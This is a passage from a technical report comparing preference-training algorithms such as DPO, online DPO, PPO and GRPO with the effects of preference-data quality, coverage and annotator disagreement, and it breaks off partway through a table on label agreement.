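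In the jumper example, generating the dryer answer helps only if the reward model scores it as bad. The reward model must have learned enough about wool from the original pairs, or its score will be misleading.

Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, also attributes much of iterative DPO's advantage to its separate preference model. Zhang then trains such a model and uses an offline algorithm, DP3O, to pass on what it has learned. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) also tries to get online benefits from fixed data, using the offline pairs to estimate the effect of training on the model's own answers. If such methods work well, offline training may be able to match the results of online training. Standard DPO, though, clearly doesn't use all the information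 in the labels.

### New labels during training

Online training has a simpler advantage when annotators or AI labellers can judge the new answers as they appear, because those judgements do add information. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical account. With a fixed dataset of $n$ pairs, the error bound shrinks in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}$$

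where $C$ is larger the more poorly the dataset covers the answers an ideal model would give. Halving the error this way takes four times as many pairs. If labels arrive during training, the first batch improves the model, its next answers are closer to the ideal ones, and $C$ falls for the next batch.

A better algorithm can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Google DeepMind that updates both the reward model and the language model as labels come in, and uses estimates of the reward model's uncertainty to guide exploration. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched offline training on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues expect the advantage to grow to a thousandfold at a million labels, but this is an extrapolation. The measured tenfold saving is already a strong argument that the choice of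 algorithm matters as much as data quality.

### Where online training falls short

In online preference training, a model learns only from answers it writes itself. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that such training can't by itself fix a problem if the model hardly ever produces the desired behavior. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), a weak version of Mistral 7B improved more from pairs written by the much stronger Qwen 2.5 72B than from pairs of its own answers, while instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B improved more from their own. This suggests that a weak model should first learn from better answers written by others.

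The reward model can also become less accurate as the language model starts to write answers unlike the labelled ones. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) warns that online training with a weak model's labels may do worse than expected unless the reward model is continually updated.

A reward model that works well on its own task can still skew what a model learns. In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. Answers also tended to get longer because the reward model tended to score longer answers higher. To limit this, the team selected checkpoints using a length-corrected score.

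### Eight algorithms and four model sizes

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares a wider range of algorithms across about 240 training runs. All the runs used one codebase, which removes much of the risk of mistaking a difference in software for a difference in algorithms. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained on grade-school math problems from GSM8K. Preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at these problems, while SFT used the dataset's reference solutions.

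Li compared eight algorithms: SFT, four offline preference methods (DPO, IPO, SimPO and KTO), and three online variants of GRPO with different loss functions (SGRPO, GSPO and CISPO). KTO learns from answers marked good or bad individually. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K test problems solved at three of the sizes.

| Algorithm | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 75.8 |
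| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO (online) | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run |
| GSPO (online) | 19.9 | 39.6 | not run |
| CISPO (online) | 0.2 | 5.2 | not run |

At 1.5B parameters, SGRPO scored 8.9 points higher than DPO but only 3.6 points higher than SFT. At 0.5B, it scored slightly lower than DPO and used 46 times as much compute as the offline methods. Li's explanation is that the 1.5B model solved enough problems to learn from its own successes, which fits the limit described above. A program can check a new GSM8K solution against the known answer, so online training on such problems can also use a more reliable signal than a reward model's score.

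SimPO was the worst offline method at the three smaller model sizes but the best at 7B. Li attributes the reversal to model size. All the 7B runs used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters, but Li discounts this as the cause because LoRA and full training gave nearly the same scores at 3B.

Much of the difference between the algorithms seems to come from formatting. In the table, an answer counts as correct only if it is in an exact format. At 7B, SimPO scored 4.9 points higher under this strict rule than under a more flexible one, while SFT scored 3.9 points lower. Under the flexible rule, SimPO scored about 80.9% and SFT about 80.3%, so nearly all of SimPO's lead disappears. Formatting also distorted the 3B results, where the untrained model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the flexible one.

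SimPO's two-point lead over DPO at 7B could be due to chance. Li found a bug that had made supposedly random repeats of the offline runs use the data in the same order. Li fixed the bug and repeated runs at 1.5B and 3B, but the 7B results still amount to a single run for each method.

### Twenty versions of DPO

Li also trained the 1.5B model with plain DPO and 19 other loss functions, five times each. Plain DPO averaged 49.8%. After a correction for multiple comparisons, none of the others was significantly better. SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

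The best, ORPO, scored 4.1 points above DPO, a lead that would have been significant without the correction. Li says the experiment could reliably detect differences of one point, but that can't be right if a 4.1-point lead wasn't significant. The bug also left 12 of the 20 versions with identical final losses in all five runs, so the repeats may have been less independent than they look. The result is good evidence against large gains from a new loss function, but it doesn't rule out gains of a few points.

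Li then tested the models trained at 1.5B on other tasks. Scores for five main methods differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 on MATH, a set of competition problems. On three tests of general reasoning, the models' average scores were within 0.47 points of each other. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training. That may be true, but training on grade-school math had hardly changed the general reasoning scores, so there was little room for differences between the algorithms.

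From all these runs Li derives a ranking of what matters, by approximate effect on GSM8K:

| Choice | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| Model size | 50 |
| Training paradigm, such as SFT or preference training | 10 |
| Online or offline | 9 |
| Loss function | 1 |

The 0.5B and 7B models were already 56 points apart before Li trained them, so most of the effect of size in the top row comes from earlier training. The one-point effect of loss functions in the bottom row applies to most offline variants of DPO, not to loss functions in general. Among the online methods, CISPO failed completely, and SGRPO beat GSPO by about 18 points at 1.5B, although the GSPO score came from an earlier point in training.

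### What remains after careful tuning

Li mostly left each DPO variant at its default settings. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned the settings in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference. They compared eight offline methods on the same data and removed two differences that had made earlier comparisons unfair.

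ORPO and ASFT normally combine SFT and preference training in one stage, so Gorbatovski and colleagues gave them a separate SFT stage like the other methods. With Llama 3.1 8B, this raised ORPO's AlpacaEval score from 14.8 to 24.1, just above DPO's 23.4, and ASFT's from 14.5 to 16.4. They also added a $\beta$ setting to both methods. They tried at least six values of $\beta$ for each of the eight methods, usually with several learning rates. On a summarization task, tuning $\beta$ raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points. Once every method had its best settings, the eight win rates on that task ranged only from 87.2% to 92.6%.

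A clearer difference remained on harder prompts. These are the scores on ArenaHard, a test with demanding user requests, for Llama 3.1 8B after SFT on UltraChat and preference training on UltraFeedback:

| Method | How the loss treats the two answers | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | Pairwise | 21.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 20.9 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 19.1 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 19.0 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 17.3 |
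| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 15.2 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 15.1 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 13.5 |

A pairwise loss depends on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, while a pointwise loss pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down separately. All four pairwise methods scored higher than the pointwise methods, by almost five points on average, and the same split appeared with Mistral 7B. The pairwise methods' scores were within 2.5 points of each other, and each score had a margin of error of about two points. With a 3-billion-parameter model, there was no clear separation.

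Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that pointwise methods waste model capacity. Even when a model already rates the better answer in a pair far above the worse one, a pointwise loss keeps pushing each answer's score, which uses capacity the model could apply to pairs it gets wrong. A pairwise loss changes little once the gap is wide enough. The researchers think this matters most at intermediate difficulty, because a model has capacity to spare on easy tasks and too little on very hard ones either to adjust each score or to correct the wrong pairs.

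The tuning by Gorbatovski and colleagues also casts doubt on SimPO's poor results in Li's smaller models. Li used a $\beta$ of 0.1 for SimPO, while the best values they found were between 0.5 and 2.0. The tasks were different, so the best settings may differ, but a badly chosen $\beta$ could account for some of the 11.5 points. Both studies indicate that a developer who already uses DPO should expect little improvement from switching to another pairwise loss.

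### Whether the algorithm matters as much as the data

"Algorithm" therefore covers choices that differ greatly in their effects. Switching from offline to online training can make a large difference, while replacing DPO with a similar loss, such as IPO or SimPO, usually makes a small one. People who disagree about how much the algorithm matters may be thinking of different choices.

PPO is also online, yet it beat DPO by less than a point on average in the 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues, while online DPO brought a 30-point gain. Differences between the tests probably explain some of this gap. The PPO comparison's average included factual knowledge, which preference training hardly changes, whereas the 30-point gain was on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares whole answers. On Math500, which has checkable answers, the gain from online DPO was 5 points.

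The evidence that online training has a large effect is stronger than the evidence that the choice of algorithm matters as much as data quality. Li's preference pairs came from math problems with checkable answers rather than from human judgements, which can be inconsistent or wrong. Gorbatovski and colleagues studied only offline methods, and their main comparison used a single preference dataset. Neither study trained the same algorithms on better and worse versions of the same labels, so they don't show whether a developer would gain more from online training or from correcting the data.

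## Why the two contributions are hard to separate

The third view is that the dispute between data and algorithms has no general answer, because the value of a preference pair depends on what the model has already learned and how the training method uses the pair. Even *When Data is the Algorithm* compares datasets only under DPO, on the grounds that dataset requirements are "highly method-dependent". A way of selecting data that works for SFT, for example, may not work for DPO.

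If that's right, a model's improvement can't be cleanly divided between the data and the algorithm, much as a rectangle's area can't be divided between its width and its height. One can still measure the effect of changing the data, but the result depends on the algorithm used.

### Pairs that help one model and not another

Under DPO, a model learns a good deal from the coffee-stained jumper pair if it leans towards recommending bleach, but almost nothing if it already advises against it.

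In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, researchers tried to measure this. For each pair, they compared the direction in which training on it would push the model's parameters with the direction that would reduce the model's loss on held-out validation pairs. The closer the match, the more the pair should help. They scored 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs this way for two small models, divided the pairs into thirds by score, and continued training on each third separately.

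Training on the lowest third of pairs made the models worse at telling chosen from rejected answers in new pairs. Only the middle third brought steady improvement. Models trained on the highest third overfitted, and their loss on new pairs fell at first and then rose. The researchers' explanation is that the validation labels are subjective, so a pair that matches them extremely well may be matching their quirks.

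Scoring 5,000 pairs took about ten hours for a model with 1 billion parameters. The researchers therefore used the model's own probabilities to build a score that took five minutes. They used this score to pick 64% of the training pairs separately for each of two larger models. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the DPO-trained model's AlpacaEval answers to those of the same model after SFT alone.

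| Pairs used for DPO | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4% | 63.9% |
| 64% selected for that model | 87.1% | 71.5% |
| The pairs left out of that selection | 61.2% | 58.3% |
| 64% selected by GPT-4's scores | 81.1% | 63.8% |
| 64% selected at random | 75.9% | 64.1% |

Selecting preference pairs by GPT-4's scores, which don't depend on the model being trained, helped Llama a little and didn't help Qwen. Both models improved by about 8 points when the pairs were selected for the specific model being trained.

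The selections overlapped more between models of the same family than between models of different families. The researchers take this as further evidence that a pair's value depends on the model, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. The low-compute score uses the model's own probabilities, so some difference between selections is inevitable, and two selections can differ mainly in pairs of roughly equal value. Training each model on the pairs selected for the other would be a more direct test.

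### How the two answers differ

Two answers usually differ in ways that have nothing to do with why one is better. Suppose the preferred answer to a question about removing a stain recommends blotting and has headings and emojis, while the rejected answer recommends bleach in a single plain sentence. A model trained on this pair might learn either to avoid recommending bleach or to use emojis.

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, proposed a measure of how much of the difference is useful. They call it the distance-calibrated reward margin:

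$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_w - r_l) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}$$

The numerator grows with the gap between the reward model's scores for the chosen answer, $r_w$, and the rejected one, $r_l$. In the denominator, $e$ is the number of token changes needed to turn one answer into the other, and $p$ is the difference between their log-probabilities under the starting model. A pair scores high if one answer is clearly better and the two are otherwise alike. Because $p$ depends on the starting model, the same pair scores differently for different models.

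Huang and Goyal took the prompts from UltraFeedback, collected answers from several models, and trained small models on the resulting datasets with DPO. A dataset's average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the gain on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone. These are the length-corrected AlpacaEval scores for two of the models:

| Source of the answers | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
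|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 12.6 | 14.2 |
| The model itself | 22.4 | 22.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15.9 | 24.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 15.5 | 19.4 |
| One from Gemma, one from Mistral | 14.1 | 20.0 |
| The same answers, with Gemma's always chosen | 13.3 | 10.3 |

The Gemma dataset is the same in both columns, yet it added 3.3 points to Llama 2 and 10.4 to Llama 3.2. DCRM didn't predict this. It rated each model's own answers well above Gemma's, which was right for Llama 2 but not for Llama 3.2, at least on this test. (On ArenaHard, both models did better with their own answers.)

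The last two rows use identical answers. In the first, a reward model picked the better answer in each pair, choosing Gemma's about 70% of the time. In the second, Gemma's answer was always labeled better because Gemma is the stronger model, and Llama 3.2 ended up worse than it started. Gemma's answers contained more emojis, and the trained models also used more of them after training.

The correlation may have another cause. Huang and Goyal generated five answers per prompt for the single-source datasets and kept the best and the worst, but had only one answer from each source for the mixed datasets. The chosen answers were therefore probably better in the datasets with high DCRM. DCRM does not include the quality of the chosen answer, which Pan and colleagues found matters more than the gap between the answers.

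Preference variance, a measure from Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, rates prompts instead of pairs. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a reward model estimates the probability that each would beat each of the others. The variance of those probabilities is the prompt's score:

$$\text{PVar}(x) = \text{Var}\big[\sigma(r(x,y_i) - r(x,y_j))\big]$$

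If a model gives two answers whose rewards differ by 2 points, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and the variance is 0.145. If the difference is only 0.2 points, the variance is 0.0025. A model that always recommends blotting, in slightly different words, would get a very low score on the jumper prompt and would learn little from another pair of its answers. A less reliable model would get a higher score on the same prompt.

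Guo and colleagues proved that, when the answers come from the model being trained, the size of a DPO update from a prompt can't exceed a constant times the cube root of this variance. Low variance therefore guarantees a small update, but a prompt with high variance may still produce an update that is small or not useful.

In one set of experiments, Llama 3.1 8B scored 36.2 on AlpacaEval after training on the half of the UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance, 34.9 after training on a random half, and 34.8 after training on the half with the lowest variance. With prompts from Chatbot Arena, the scores were 36.2, 33.6 and 32.9, in the same order. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a sampling error of one or two points is normal, and several of these gaps are no larger than that. But the ranking was mostly the same across two models and two datasets, so chance is less likely to explain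 all of the differences.

Training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts gave a score of 34.3, compared with 32.5 for training on all of them. GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's judgements, although Guo and colleagues describe the labels in this run as human.

### Coverage

The value of a dataset also depends on whether it contains the kinds of answers that the trained model will give, which researchers call coverage. If the source of the dataset's answers would recommend white vinegar once in a thousand answers, and the trained model recommends it half the time, the model recommends it 500 times as often as the source, and the labels contain very little information about what the model now does.

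Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, defined two levels of coverage. Global coverage sets a limit $C$ on this ratio for every model that training could possibly produce:

$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} \le C \quad \text{for all } \pi$$

They assume that the answers in the dataset come from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Local coverage requires the same limit only for models within a certain KL divergence of the starting model. They proved that global coverage is necessary to guarantee that DPO reaches the best model, while local coverage is enough for reinforcement learning against a reward model.

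The reason is that DPO measures drift only on the answers in its dataset, which also explains the three-answer example from Xu and colleagues. That example assumed that annotators never disagree and that DPO's implied rewards could be arbitrarily wrong. Song and colleagues showed that the failure remains without those assumptions.

This doesn't make PPO safe with every dataset. Song and colleagues note that even a small KL divergence can allow a very large ratio for a rare answer, so local coverage can also be poor in practice.

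In theory, DPO does best when the data is broad, while PPO has an advantage when the model has to explore beyond the data. For the strongest models, *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) questions whether any dataset fixed in advance can be broad enough. How much an algorithm adds therefore depends partly on the dataset.

Song and colleagues also tested HyPO, a hybrid method that applies DPO's loss to the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on new answers from the model. It needs no labels for the new answers and no reward model. HyPO did better than DPO at summarizing Reddit posts and on AlpacaEval. Changing the algorithm therefore recovered some of the lost performance with the same labels, although someone who saw only the DPO result might well have blamed the narrow dataset.

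Besides coverage, the models' limitations can affect which method wins. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives a theoretical account of how. If the reward model can't represent the true preferences but the language model can represent the ideal behavior, DPO has the advantage. If only the language model falls short, the reward-model route does at least as well as DPO. If both models fall short, neither method is better in general.

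How much a change of algorithm helps also depends on the number of labels. Suppose preferences could depend on $d$ features of an answer but depend on only $k$ of them. With $n$ labels, the error of a suitably designed reward model shrinks roughly as $k \log d / n$, while DPO's shrinks no faster than $d/n$. For 10 relevant features out of 1,000, that is about $69/n$ against $1{,}000/n$, ignoring constants. With enough labels both errors become negligible, so a change of algorithm that helps a lot on a small dataset can make no difference on a huge one.

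### "8% from data, 2.5% from PPO"

The abstract of *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports that high-quality preference data improves instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%, and that PPO outperforms DPO by up to 2.5% in math. These figures do not show that data matters three times as much as the algorithm, because they are maximum gains on different tasks.

But the two figures have different baselines. The 8% is the difference between a model trained with DPO on a good dataset and a model that had no preference training, so it includes whatever DPO contributed. The 2.5% is the difference between two algorithms on the same data. The figures also concern different skills.

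A fairer comparison for instruction following makes the data look even more important. Across the five datasets that Ivison and colleagues used with both algorithms, DPO scores range from 46.6 to 52.8, a gap of 6.2 points. PPO beats DPO by at most 1.6 points on any of these datasets, and by 0.1 on average.

For reasoning, the category that includes math, however, switching from DPO to PPO on the Nectar dataset alone adds 5.4 points, more than the 5.1-point spread between the best and worst datasets under DPO. Nectar ranks last of the five datasets for reasoning under DPO but second under PPO, so whether it is good data for reasoning depends on the algorithm.

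The share of an improvement credited to the data or the algorithm can also depend on which is changed first. Moving from HH-RLHF with DPO to UltraFeedback with PPO raises the overall score from 57.8 to 62.2. If the dataset is changed first, the new data adds 3.2 points and PPO then adds 1.2. If the algorithm is changed first, PPO adds 0.1 points and the new data then adds 4.3.

### A two-way analysis

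A standard way to avoid the problem of order is to average over all the combinations and divide the variation in scores among the dataset, the algorithm, and their interaction, which is the extent to which the algorithm's effect changes with the dataset. The shares below are this report's own calculations from the scores that Ivison and colleagues published.

| Dataset | DPO | PPO | Mean | Distance from 58.06 |
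|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 61.60 | +3.54 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 58.55 | +0.49 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 57.85 | −0.21 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 57.00 | −1.06 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 55.30 | −2.76 |
| Mean | 57.72 | 58.40 | 58.06 | |

1. Total variation: subtract 58.06 from each of the ten scores, square the results and add them up. This gives 44.78.
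2. Dataset: square the five distances in the last column and add them up, which gives 21.56. Each dataset has two scores, so double it to get 43.11.
3. Algorithm: each algorithm's mean is 0.34 from 58.06. Ten times 0.34 squared is 1.16.
4. Interaction: the remainder is 44.78 − 43.11 − 1.16 = 0.51.

The dataset therefore accounts for about 96% of the variation, the algorithm for 3% and the interaction for 1%. The same steps for coding give 24.39, 21.32 and 11.65 out of 57.36, which is a very different split. The table adds the results for four other categories, with rounded shares:

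| Score | Dataset | Algorithm | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| Instruction following | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| Safety | 89% | 2% | 9% |
| Truthfulness | 88% | 5% | 8% |
| Reasoning | 52% | 12% | 35% |
| Coding | 43% | 37% | 20% |

The overall average understates the algorithm's effect because PPO's gains in coding and its losses in truthfulness partly cancel. Developers of coding assistants and developers of general chatbots could reasonably disagree about which of the ten models' results matter.

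The 96% also makes the gap look larger than it is in the scores, because the method squares every distance from the overall mean. A dataset's mean is typically about 2.1 points from the overall mean and an algorithm's is 0.34, a ratio of about 6 to 1, which becomes 37 to 1 when squared.

### What the shares depend on

These percentages describe ten particular models and would change with a different choice of datasets or algorithms. Removing Nectar from the coding analysis reverses the ranking, raising the algorithm's share to 44% and lowering the dataset's to 38%. The overall result is less sensitive to such choices, but it still depends on them. If PPO had beaten DPO by 5 points on every dataset, the algorithm would account for about 59% of the variation. Xu and colleagues found an even larger gap, 26 points, between a basic and a well-tuned version of PPO on programming problems.

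Another difficulty is that the table has only one score per combination, so a real interaction can't be distinguished from chance. Random errors with a standard deviation of 0.36 points per score would be enough to produce the whole interaction in the overall averages. Errors of that size are plausible. Ivison and colleagues report 62.2 for PPO on UltraFeedback in their main comparison and 61.7 for the same set-up elsewhere in the paper. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), scores from three DPO runs with different random seeds had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points.

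The coding interaction is larger, and it would take errors of about 1.7 points to produce it by chance. Errors that large are possible for a single skill. When Li trained models five times with each of several DPO variants, the standard deviation on a math test ranged from 0.6 to 2.4 points, and was 2.3 for plain DPO. The reversal with Nectar might also disappear if the experiment were repeated.

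The dataset's share also includes more than the effect of label quality, because the five datasets differ in their prompts, in who wrote the answers and in who judged them. Chatbot Arena also has only about a third as many pairs as each of the others. In another experiment in the same paper, Ivison and colleagues split UltraFeedback by the source of its prompts and trained a model on each part with DPO. GPT-4 judged the answers in every part, and the models' overall scores ranged from 56.7 to 58.9. That spread may reflect the prompts, but it may also reflect the size of the parts, which varied from 811 pairs to about 21,000.

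### An experiment that would answer the question

What is missing is an experiment that changes the quality of the labels and nothing else, and does so under several algorithms. It might look like this:

- **Labels.** Start with one set of prompts and answers and have several experts label each pair carefully. Then make three worse versions of the same dataset by reversing, say, 10%, 20% and 40% of the labels. A further version could contain a systematic error, such as favoring longer answers.
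- **Algorithms.** Train with offline DPO, online DPO and PPO. Each reward model must learn from the same version of the labels as the offline run, unlike the one in the chat experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues.
- **Model sizes.** Use at least three, since the ranking of algorithms can change with size.
- **Repeats.** Train every combination five times, with a different data order each time.
- **Tuning.** Give each algorithm the same budget for adjusting its settings on every version of the data. Ivison and colleagues tuned theirs in pilot runs on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, and those settings may have suited the other three datasets less well.
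- **Tests.** Combine tasks that a program can check with judgements by people who didn't label the training data.

An experiment with four versions of the labels, three algorithms, three model sizes and five repeats would take 180 runs, before any tuning. Li ran about 240, though on small models and mostly with offline methods that need little compute. The compute required is probably why nobody repeats the larger runs. For a 13B model on UltraFeedback, Ivison and colleagues needed about nine hours for DPO and three days for PPO, on a cluster of up to 256 chips. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares ways to select pairs for online DPO, and shows that a grid of models, datasets, judges and repeated runs is feasible for a narrower question.

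Repeated runs matter most for estimating the interaction between dataset and algorithm. If a single score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between PPO's lead on one dataset and its lead on another has a standard error of 1 point. In the 2024 scores, PPO's lead ranged from 0.1 to 1.2 points, so the largest difference between datasets, 1.1 points, is barely more than one standard error. Five runs per combination would reduce the standard error to 0.45 points.

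The results would be easy to read on a graph with label quality on the horizontal axis and one line for each algorithm. If the lines were parallel, the two contributions would add up and could be compared. If the lines moved apart as the labels improved, better labels would be worth more to a developer with a better algorithm. If they came together, the better algorithm would be compensating for bad labels, and a developer who already had good labels would have less reason to use it. In each case, a developer could compare the points gained for each 10% of labels corrected with the cost of correcting them.

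## How far annotators agree, and what disagreement does to the model

Paying to correct labels makes sense only if someone can tell which labels are wrong. Preference datasets rarely include verified correct labels, so developers usually look at inter-annotator agreement instead, which is how often different annotators give the same label to the same pair of responses.

### Raw agreement and kappa

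Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two annotators choose the same answer. It can look better than it should, because two people tossing coins would still agree on half of all two-way choices. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. If two annotators agree on 70% of evenly split two-way choices, kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators.

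Correcting for chance can greatly lower measured agreement. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four AI labellers judged the faithfulness of 1,139 legal answers and agreed 84.3% of the time. But one label was so common that they would have agreed 74.7% of the time by chance, so kappa was only 0.379.

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three experts, all with at least a master's degree, compare each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Raw agreement was 71.4%, lower than for the legal answers, but kappa was higher, at 0.428. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. The comparisons were hard by design, because the researchers had kept only the two best reports on each question.

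Agreement also varied by subject. Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation, 0.476 for science and technology, 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. If choices were evenly split, raw agreement would be about 75% in law and 67% in the arts.

Agreement on ordinary chat answers is no better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, two public datasets with several annotators per pair. The version of kappa used gives partial credit when annotators' ratings are close.

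Agreement can be converted into a label error rate by assuming that every pair has one right answer and that annotators make mistakes independently, though both assumptions are doubtful. If two annotators are each wrong on 20% of pairs, both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. By the same arithmetic, the experts' 71.4% agreement implies that each was wrong about 17% of the time.

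### Mistakes, unclear instructions and differences of view

Annotators can disagree because of mistakes, gaps in the guidelines or differences in taste. An annotator who skims the two answers about the coffee-stained jumper might pick bleach by mistake, and would probably reverse that choice after a second look. If both answers recommend blotting, but one relies on a product the user may not own and the guidelines don't say whether that matters, annotators will judge it differently. Even with clear guidelines and two correct answers, one person may prefer a two-line reply and another a full explanation.

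Zhang and colleagues read samples of disputed pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and recorded what seemed to divide the annotators. These are the most common causes, and a pair can have several:

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answers | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
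| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

One prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer the model described itself in character, while in the other it printed a command prompt and waited for input. Either is a fair reading of the request.

Only the errors row clearly points to annotators' mistakes, since one annotator may have missed a fault that another noticed. But the table probably understates carelessness. Nearly any two answers differ in length or format, so a researcher can usually find a sensible reason for a disagreement, even if an annotator clicked the wrong button.

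Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a more systematic way to separate the causes. They borrow from survey research, which has long treated an answer as an imperfect measurement of something else. The label $Y$ that annotator $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$ depends on several parts:

$$Y_{ijt} \sim f(\mu_j + \delta_{ij},\ \beta_j,\ \rho_i,\ \sigma_{ijt})$$

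- $\mu_j$ is the shared truth about the item, if there is one, and $\delta_{ij}$ is how far this annotator's considered view departs from it.
- $\beta_j$ is the item's difficulty or ambiguity, which affects everyone.
- $\rho_i$ is the annotator's stable tendency to make certain errors, such as missing sarcasm.
- $\sigma_{ijt}$ is a momentary slip, from tiredness or distraction.

Slips are random noise, so they cancel out as more people label the same item. Stable tendencies cancel out only if they differ between annotators. An ambiguous instruction can mislead everyone in the same way, and the solution is to rewrite it. When people hold different views, collecting more labels gives a more precise measure of how opinion is divided, but it doesn't reveal a correct answer. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, likewise separates systematic variation, which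 a model can learn, from random variation.

Chew and colleagues reanalysed 500 items on which four annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Two months after labelling, the same annotators had reviewed everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were. When the researchers counted any departure from the consensus as an error, error rates varied more between items than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale). When they counted only labels that the annotator later rejected, error rates varied more between annotators (1.19) than between items (0.05). Most annotators stood by their labels even on ambiguous items, and some pairs consistently accepted each other's reasoning.

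The researchers conclude that this task is better described as having several defensible readings than as having one true answer with noise around it. Four annotators are too few to support much confidence in that conclusion, and two people may accept each other's reasoning because they share a bad habit. The test is still useful. Treating one answer as correct is defensible if most of the variation comes from difficult items, but if it comes from stable differences between people, a single "correct" label hides those differences.

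Some annotators may also have no settled preference about the answers they compare. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that researchers should distinguish these annotators from those who want different things.

### What disagreement does to a reward model

Suppose three of four annotators prefer answer A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model trained on all four labels should score A about 1.1 points above the other answer, which corresponds to a 75% chance of being preferred. If the developer keeps only the majority label, training continues to widen that gap.

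Zhang and colleagues found that reward models score two answers almost as far apart when annotators disagree about them as when they agree. One model, trained on average HelpSteer2 scores, put the preferred answer 1.57 points ahead when annotators agreed and 1.34 points ahead when they strongly favored opposite answers. Keeping every annotator's label instead of averaging them did not fix this. A language model trained against such a reward model learns to give the answers one group of annotators prefers, as if all of them agreed.

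Stable differences between groups of annotators also affect the trained model. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated answers to gender-related prompts. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. The researchers then used DPO to train separate models on equal numbers of men's and women's ratings. The models trained on women's ratings wrote slightly less toxic answers, an effect that appeared across seven models.

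### When less agreed data did well

If disagreement were mostly error, keeping only unanimous labels should produce a better reward model. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta in *CharacterFlywheel*, using conversations with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Three annotators independently judged which of two replies was more engaging. The researchers built three training sets from these labels: only the unanimous pairs, all pairs with all three labels kept for each, and all pairs with one label picked at random for each.

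They also tested each reward model on pairs with a single random label and on unanimous pairs. The table gives the share of test labels that the models predicted correctly.

| Training labels | Single-label test | Unanimous test |
|---|---|---|
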